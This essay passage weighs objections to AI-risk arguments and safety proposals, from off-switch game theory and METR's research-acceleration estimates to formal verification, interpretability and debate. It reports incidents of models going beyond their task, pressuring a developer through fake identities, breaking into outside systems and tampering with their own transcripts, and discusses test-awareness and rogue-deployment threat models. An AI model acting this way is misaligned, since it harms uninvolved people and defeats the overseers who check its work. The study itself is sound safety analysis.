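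Reviewers' written objections can reveal more about what they want than acceptance rates can. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) relies mainly on argument. It says that if developers trained AGI, meaning AI that surpasses people at many critical tasks, like today's most capable models, it could learn to deceive its trainers for higher reward, acquire goals that persist in unfamiliar situations, and seek power to pursue those goals.

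ICLR published the paper in 2024. According to a comment on Ngo's earlier forum version, *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* (2022), this was the first time a major machine learning conference had accepted a high-level case for misalignment as an existential risk. Readers had criticised that version in detail, and one deliberately took the position of a sceptical machine learning researcher.

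These criticisms resemble those in the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a theoretical paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The paper proves that a system can do great harm by optimising only some of the things people care about. Both groups raised versions of the same four problems, although the forum readers were mostly sympathetic and, unlike the NeurIPS reviewers, had no vote on publication.

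Ngo wrote that the most valuable research would probably depend more on detailed reasoning about how methods scale to AGI than on solving early versions of the problems in existing systems. One reader wanted a better defence of this claim and had higher hopes for experiments. The reader playing the sceptic noticed that Ngo's case against using some AGIs to supervise others rested on a single footnote about collusion. A NeurIPS reviewer thought more examples from near-term safety would be useful. Ngo and colleagues later added more direct experimental evidence to their paper.

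**Unclear definitions.** Ngo admitted that the forum version defined AGI imprecisely, but said that important scientific concepts often start out vague, as "energy" did in the 17th century. Another reader thought two stages of the argument matched the usual distinction between giving a system the right objective and getting it to adopt that objective, but Ngo disagreed. The NeurIPS paper had mathematical definitions, but a reviewer complained that its model of human preferences was unconnected to the standard models.

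**Doubtful assumptions.** One forum reader questioned the claim that AGI would think much faster than people, because larger models generally run more slowly. Ngo accepted that the wording was probably misleading and changed it. The first NeurIPS reviewer liked the simple mathematical setting but objected that it required quite strong assumptions. A theorem about misalignment evidently doesn't satisfy a reader who doubts that its conditions describe real systems.

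The NeurIPS reviewer who welcomed near-term examples didn't want to require them for acceptance, because "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too". Somebody had probably suggested otherwise, since reviewers seldom defend a principle that nobody has questioned. On the forum, a reader praised Ngo for writing within the methods of the machine learning community and thought other communities would need their own introductions.

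Experimental papers can avoid some of these problems. At ICLR 2025, four reviewers gave scores of 10, 8, 10 and 10 to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. The paper shows that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a chatbot's answer, so an attacker who gets past those words can often obtain the rest. A reviewer can check this on existing models without believing anything about AGI. Gates and Burns found that researchers prefer such technical material.

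However, one outstanding paper can't show that reviewers generally favour experiments, and neither of the two argumentative papers failed. A fair comparison would take a random sample of experimental and argumentative papers from ICLR's records, including rejected ones, and count how often reviewers raised each objection.

### Position papers

NeurIPS and ICML now have separate tracks for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. NeurIPS invites position papers that advance "a new perspective, idea, or research direction", so authors no longer have to present an argument as if it were an experimental result. Reviewers still judge novelty, rigour and significance, but have little guidance on what rigour means for a claim about the future.

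In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) examined the 191 papers from 2025 with public reviews. They used a language model to classify each paper's main claim, and a human expert who didn't know the model's answers gave the same answer 81% of the time. About 75% of the papers proposed improving an existing practice, such as a flawed benchmark. Only 17% proposed a direction the field was not already pursuing. Yang, Li and Liu's example of such a proposal is the claim that "ML safety should be a mainstream research agenda".

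Reviewers rated papers proposing improvements and papers proposing new directions almost identically, at 6.24 and 6.29 on a ten-point scale. Papers more closely tied to evidence, such as a measurement or a proposed experiment, didn't score noticeably higher. This counts against the idea that reviewers in these tracks penalise ambition or insist on data.

The sample may be misleading, however, because authors could withdraw badly reviewed papers from public view. ICML's public pool contains 73 accepted papers and 23 rejected ones, which would imply an acceptance rate of 76%, far above the real one. If authors withdrew ambitious papers more often than other papers, the remaining ambitious papers would look better received than the full set.

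Yang, Li and Liu suspect that many researchers never write such papers because hiring committees may dismiss them as speculation and reviewers find them hard to assess. The similar ratings give little support to the second reason, but a researcher who expects hostility may avoid writing one even if that expectation is wrong.

Only one of the 191 papers explicitly stated what observation would undermine its position. Yang, Li and Liu contrast this with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that described five kinds of safety problem and proposed experiments on each, many of which later researchers took up. Someone arguing about systems that nobody has built could likewise name an experimental result on current models that would count against the argument, giving a sceptical reviewer something to check.

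## Testing the objections to the claimed risks

Yang, Li and Liu found that only one of 191 position papers said what observation would undermine its position. It is also worth asking sceptics of AI risk what would undermine their objections, because many of these make testable claims. Five of these objections, which we know mostly from published researchers, are that AI systems are tools without goals, that people can switch them off, that present methods will not reach general ability, that forecasts merely extend trend lines, and that nobody has explained how a catastrophe would happen.

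### Tools without goals

One objection is that a language model turns text into more text, and pursues only what a developer or user tells it to, until the task ends. If this is right, instrumental convergence does not apply, because self-protection only helps an agent whose goal lasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it like "a separate species".

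A system that pursued a goal nobody had given it, across unrelated tasks and against instructions, would refute the objection that AI systems are tools without goals of their own. If a system instead took harmful, unauthorised steps to finish an assigned task, that would not refute the objection, but it would show that a tool can be dangerous without having its own goals.

Tests in 2026 produced plenty of this second kind of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.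 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used false identities to pressure a software developer who had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

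Neither fault requires a goal that outlasts the task. When Anthropic monitored a later model, Mythos 5.1, it found a group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, and judged that the actions served the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal". Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception in this monitoring.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

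Newer models often suspect they are being tested, so it is hard to know how much of this improvement would carry over to real work. To measure the effect of this suspicion, Anthropic has an investigator examine the model's internal workings and a judge score whether awareness of a test shaped an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

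cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. A model might behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

A low rate of violations is weak evidence about a model that nearly always suspects a test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model breaks the rules in 3% of test scenarios, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, its violation rate in the other 57% is about 5%. If it suspects a test in 95% of scenarios, its violation rate in the remaining 5% is 60%.

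Even a test that no model could recognise as a test would leave open whether models have lasting goals, because each run begins with a fresh task. A model that takes a stray password in 3% of runs might have a persistent drive for access, or a habit that training rewarded because stray passwords help to finish tasks. To tell these apart, testers would have to give one model many unrelated tasks in which pursuing the suspected goal gets in the way of finishing the task, and see whether the model pursued it anyway.

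The objection is right that there is no clear case of a model with independent, lasting goals, but this is not reassuring. Marta, the invented engineer whose model hid the complaint form, would recognise the behaviour in AISI's test as a more capable version of the same fault.

### The off switch

One objection is that somebody owns the computers an AI system runs on and can unplug them. A person who holds this objection can accept that a system may misbehave, and even that it may have goals, because its owner could still unplug it. Sceptics have added that no machine would resist unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. Omohundro answers that self-preservation follows from almost any goal. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

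*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this dispute mathematically as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

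Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a human who judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by waiting and leaving its off switch alone. It has no survival instinct to overcome, because the human presses the switch only when that serves the robot's own aim.

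Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for any spread of possible values, a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide whether it should act. It gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let *e* be the chance that the human misjudges the action, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, and acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10.

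| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 5% of the time | Wait for a judge who errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |

When the robot is at least 50% confident, waiting beats acting only if *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to misjudge the action than the robot is. A robot that is 60% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. One that is 99% sure should ignore a human who errs 5% of the time, and one that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never errs.

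People make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that the human permits an action worth *U* at 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. With β at 5, the human misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time. Their example of a human whom the machine should overrule is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's objective is clear, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

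A follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), describes the requirement as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. That balance will be hard to keep as systems improve, because in the game a system that understands its work better than its supervisors do has less reason to defer to them. Overruling them does no harm if the system's confidence is justified, but a system that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it has the same incentive. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, which alignment researchers do not know how to guarantee.

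The theorem therefore shows what a designer should aim for, but we can learn little from it about how current language models behave, since developers don't build them to calculate human benefit. For that we need actual incidents, and the recent ones suggest a more ordinary weakness in the objection, which is that somebody has to know there is a reason to press the switch.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during evaluations. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while collecting material for outside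 reviewers. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on separate security evaluations. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide the evidence.

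These were failures to contain models and notice problems, not failed attempts to shut a model down. The objection holds when a model runs on its developer's own machines and somebody has caught it misbehaving, but not when its operators learn of the problem seven months later or when it has copied itself elsewhere.

### Present methods and general ability

Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The best argument for their view is that recent models owe much of their skill in mathematics and programming to training that depends on automatic checks. The model attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. Nobody can write such a check for running a hospital or choosing a good research question, so the method may produce models that are brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at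 most other work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they see "a growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

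Competent open-ended work in many fields, by models built with today's methods, would count against the objection. So would a gap that kept closing.

Models' ability on tasks with checkable results is no longer in doubt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. To formalise a proof is to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. The models also designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A sceptic can no longer argue that present methods only rearrange what people already know.

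Evidence on open-ended work is more mixed. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that produced its own research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. But workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and a single acceptance is weak evidence because reviewers disagree so often, so this does little to counter the rejections that Kapoor and colleagues report. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

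General ability remains unproved, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may be right that open-ended work needs more than present methods. But the meaning of "present methods" keeps changing. In early 2022 it mostly meant training larger models on more text, and it now includes learning from attempts whose results are checked. A sceptic could be right each time that current methods are incomplete, and general systems could still arrive soon because somebody added what was missing.

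Models may also be dangerous without being good at most intellectual work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did not need such general ability. If models stay much better at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones, their programming and hacking will improve faster than the judgement needed to supervise them.

### Extending the trend line

Many forecasts of very capable AI extrapolate from past progress. Extrapolation doesn't explain why progress happened, so it can't show when progress will stop. Past AI forecasts have failed in this way. This objection would be weaker if forecasters could explain what drives the trend, or if the trend continued after they published their forecasts.

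The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, found that they grew about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

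The trend bent upwards, which counts against the sceptics who expected it to flatten, but also confirms that the growth rate was never fixed. Starting from tasks that take a person eight hours, models would reach tasks that take a month (160 hours of work) in about 2.7 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power that goes to training by trial and error.

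The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A forecaster who extrapolates from these measurements is therefore uncertain about both current capabilities and the future rate of progress. This makes the objection a good reason to distrust exact dates, but not to expect slow progress, since Todd found that experts have mostly underestimated progress in recent years.

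### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Recursive self-improvement would explain the trend line, which currently has no explanation. Whether it has begun is probably the most important factual dispute about AI risk in late 2026, and the people who know most about it work for the companies involved.

A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the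 current acceleration to AI assistance.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how uncertain the estimate is. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR says much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

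The range matters more than it seems to, because progress depends on more than researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons backwards from the doubled pace in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through better software and through more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of that growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double.

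Better software requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no extra computing power, tripling the rate of software improvement takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported. Under the same assumptions, the results vary widely across METR's range.

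| Overall acceleration | Required acceleration of software | Required increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

At the bottom of the range, AI is a good programming tool. Near the top, each researcher does in a day what used to take a month of working days. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. People who raise the trend-line objection warn against this kind of forecast.

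Progress accelerates if what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, *r*, is above 1. If *r* is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

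Chan and colleagues list shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take three months or more as possible obstacles to an explosion. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though they think newer systems are getting close. Their co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the subject unusually well but also have an unusual stake in it.

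How far automation seems to have gone also depends on what one measures. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision was much lower, at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may automate AI research and want better tests for it. They object that most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and this objection also applies to much of METR's evidence. They also argue that faster AI progress would not transform society at the same speed. If AI discovered drugs ten times faster, for example, clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and hospitals changed how they run them.

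Bottlenecks are a strong argument against forecasts of sudden prosperity, but a weaker one against forecasts of harm, because they may delay defences against AI as well as its benefits. Chan and colleagues note that a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would probably agree with part of this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks.

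AI is very likely speeding up some AI research at Anthropic, but nobody outside the AI companies can say by how much, and outsiders may not find out soon. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release.

### A danger without a mechanism

Tim van Erven complained that the AI Impacts survey asked about extinction without saying how it would come about. A prediction with no causal chain is hard to test, and a sceptic can fairly refuse to give it a probability. To answer the objection, an advocate would have to write down the steps leading to extinction so that others could check each one separately.

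Several people have now done so. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann gave one version in the paper that ICLR accepted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a threat model for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, with specific pathways to harm and numbered claims about why the risk from its current models is low. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways the company could be wrong, such as underestimating how often models recognise that they are being tested.

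A risk report gives critics claims to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

The evidence for the separate steps of a loss of control is very uneven. Earlier in 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that agents working inside these companies were able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without anybody knowing.

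| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent does unauthorised harm to finish a task | Observed in nine of 43 runs of AISI's test |
| It tries to evade oversight | Observed when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their transcripts |
| Agents keep running without anyone's knowledge | A minimal version was plausible, in METR's judgement |
| They keep a goal that conflicts with people's | No clear case, and current tests are poorly suited to finding one |
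| They become too capable for anyone to stop | Rests on argument and on disputed evidence about recursive self-improvement |

The objection is therefore out of date for the early steps, which have happened in tests and sometimes affected real people, but it still applies to the later ones. Chan and colleagues write that networks of agents outside their operators' control could become persistent and hard to contain, and that the outcome might at the extreme be human extinction, but they refer readers to other work for how such networks would lead to extinction.

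A sceptic can accept the first two rows and still reasonably put a low probability on the last. But an engineer who demands a reproducible failure now has one to study, and can think it worth fixing without having a view about extinction.

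## Testing the objections to the proposed solutions

Engineers who agree that the failures of 2026 need fixing can still disagree about how to fix them. Each of the four ambitious proposals has its own critics. A working engineer has made one of the bluntest arguments against formal guarantees, and interpretability researchers have criticised their own favourite method. The objections to a slowdown come more from politicians and a security professional than from machine learning researchers. Nearly all of the experiments come from published researchers.

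### Formal guarantees

The scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A toy controller for a water plant shows what each part does. A sensor measures how far the chlorine in a tank has fallen below its target, and a tiny neural network decides how much to add in the next hour. If *d* is the measured shortfall in milligrams per litre, the network calculates

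dose = max(0, *d*) − max(0, *d* − 4).

The specification requires every hourly dose to lie between 0 and 4. The verifier can prove this for every possible reading by checking three cases. If *d* is below 0, both terms are 0, so the dose is 0. If *d* is between 0 and 4, the dose equals *d*. If *d* is above 4, the dose is *d* − (*d* − 4), which is 4.

Suppose the sensor breaks and reports a shortfall of 10 every hour. The network adds 4 milligrams per litre each time, and after five hours it has added 20, far too much for drinking water. Every dose met the specification, so the proof is still correct. The engineers could instead specify a limit on the total chlorine in the tank, but then they would need a world model of how fast chlorine breaks down and how sensors fail. Even that proof would not cover the harmful by-products that chlorine forms with rotting leaves, unless the engineers had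 thought to include them.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want". Engineers routinely write specifications for limited properties, such as a robot arm avoiding collisions, but nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A simpler measure of harm may work until a capable system optimises against it and finds cases where the measure differs from actual harm.

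The engineer's case comes from *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use. The speaker likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the field's methods, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but the proof would then describe a different system from the one that runs.

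The speaker also thinks a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. One proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. The speaker thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker would rather have researchers list the threats directly and argue about each one.

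Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Safe for 100 steps | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for 10,000 steps |
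|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The figures are minimums, so the real system might do better. But they show how accurate a world model must be before a long-running agent gets a useful guarantee, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure ε for a model of human society. A low average error might not be enough either. Yu (2026) reviewed the literature in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions. In an online reply to critics, Omohundro writes that weak models often suffice against a typical human adversary, but that a powerful AI will look for flaws in the model and exploit them.

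Their second reply is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so an accurate model must be possible. This is a good argument that such a model can exist, but it might exist only inside the AI, where nobody can read it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest allowing for a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them, but the wider the range, the less the system is allowed to do. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did could hardly drive at all.

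Third, they point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is right, and the tests that the engineer might prefer also depend on such assumptions.

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI has done so sooner than they planned for. Dalrymple was then directing Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialised machine learning for this work, but cancelled that part of the programme because general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire the skills anyway, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). A year later, Anthropic's models formalised the proof of Fermat's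 Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Fermat's Last Theorem, however, is unusually easy to specify. No positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number above 2. The statement fits on one line, mentions nothing in the physical world, and means the same to every mathematician. Making proofs easier to produce does not help anyone write such a line for Marta's satisfied customer. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to check.

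AI can also propose specifications and search for cases they handle badly, but a person must still recognise those cases as harmful. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous concept must leave something out. If so, better AI won't make such specifications complete. But an incomplete specification can still exclude a known harm, just as the dosing limit excluded a single massive dose.

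ARIA has also scaled down its political aim. It originally planned to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that requires proofs. Ammann says timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading test case in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

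The maintainer of Hypothesis broadly supports using AI to write verified software of this kind, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making AI itself safe. A user can ask even a modest tool which action to take next, feed the answer to a robot and repeat. The robot could then be following terrible advice even if the program around the tool had no flaws.

### Full reverse engineering

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model seems to assign each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers, so that it can represent more concepts than it has numbers. Researchers therefore need a way to find these directions.

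A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to do this. It has a large dictionary of directions and learns to rebuild each list of numbers, *x*, by adding up only a few of those directions. If *f*ᵢ is the strength of direction *d*ᵢ, training reduces the error ‖*x* − Σ*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The dictionaries in *Shaped SAEs* (2026), for example, have about 16,000 directions, of which roughly 40 or 80 are active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction and give it a label, such as "legal contracts". With a complete and accurate dictionary, an inspector could read the model's internal state as a list of concepts and look for deception among them.

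The usual alternative is a linear probe, which is much simpler. Researchers collect examples with and without some property and use them to fit a weight for each number in the list. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and flags the property if the total is high enough. It detects only the property it was trained on.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on a practical task, spotting users who wanted help with something harmful. They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests, some of them disguised with "jailbreaks" (wording meant to get round a model's safety training). They tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

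The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. About 20 entries together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed numbers instead of the originals, and these did significantly worse too. The autoencoder had evidently lost information about harmful intent. This is a bigger problem for full reverse engineering than a poor result in a comparison, because an inspector who wants to rule out a hidden goal needs a description with nothing important missing.

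Other tests gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. Newer designs have made little difference. The design in *Shaped SAEs* clearly beat older autoencoders on a popular benchmark, but only marginally on Kantamneni's 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features are known. Linear probes scored 0.974 out of 1 at detecting them, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

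Readable labels can also mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes autoencoders trained on language models that had random parameters and so had learned nothing. In many settings, these autoencoders got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders partly frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones on a detection task that used five entries at a time.

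Defenders of the approach have two reasonable replies. The first is that the fault may lie in the autoencoder and not in the search for directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can also fail on unfamiliar data when a model represents more concepts than it has numbers. In its toy example, sparse coding, an older technique that works out the best combination afresh for each input, recovers concepts that an autoencoder misses. The second reply is that results depend on which method autoencoders are compared with, as the critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes. Some favourable studies used a probe that read only the numbers for the last word of a text, and a probe that combines all the words is harder to beat. The survey adds that this can't explain every disagreement between studies.

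Smith and colleagues moved most of their effort away from autoencoders. They still found them helpful for catching flaws in their own data, such as harmless requests that tended to end in brackets. They also admitted that fixable faults are very hard to tell from fundamental ones. But they doubted that a model contains one true set of concepts to find.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the new direction that December. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example involving Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in tests for misalignment, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared the model's internal numbers on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so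 the researchers could measure its behaviour properly without a complete account of the network.

Nanda's team now starts from a safety goal, chooses a similar task that can be measured on current models, and aims to check after about two weeks whether an idea helps. Nanda reports that autoencoders are good for generating explanations nobody expected, but perform worse than simpler tools when researchers already know what they are looking for.

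This is a sensible way to get results, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved. A probe finds only the kind of deception that somebody has already described and labelled. Autoencoders may suggest other kinds, but their dictionaries of features are incomplete, so finding nothing suspicious in them doesn't show that there is no deception. The engineers' objection that full reverse engineering is unrealistic has therefore grown stronger since 2024, although the case for using interpretability as an everyday tool has also improved.

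### Debate and weak judges

Debate is the form of scalable oversight with the clearest theory behind it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei set it out in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Suppose a judge wants the total of 1,024 numbers but has time to look up only one.

1. Model A states a total, and model B disputes it.
2. A states separate totals for the first 512 numbers and the last 512. The judge checks that the two add up to A's original figure.
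3. If the original figure was wrong, at least one of the new ones must be wrong too, and B picks it.
4. A divides that half again and B picks again. After ten rounds one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

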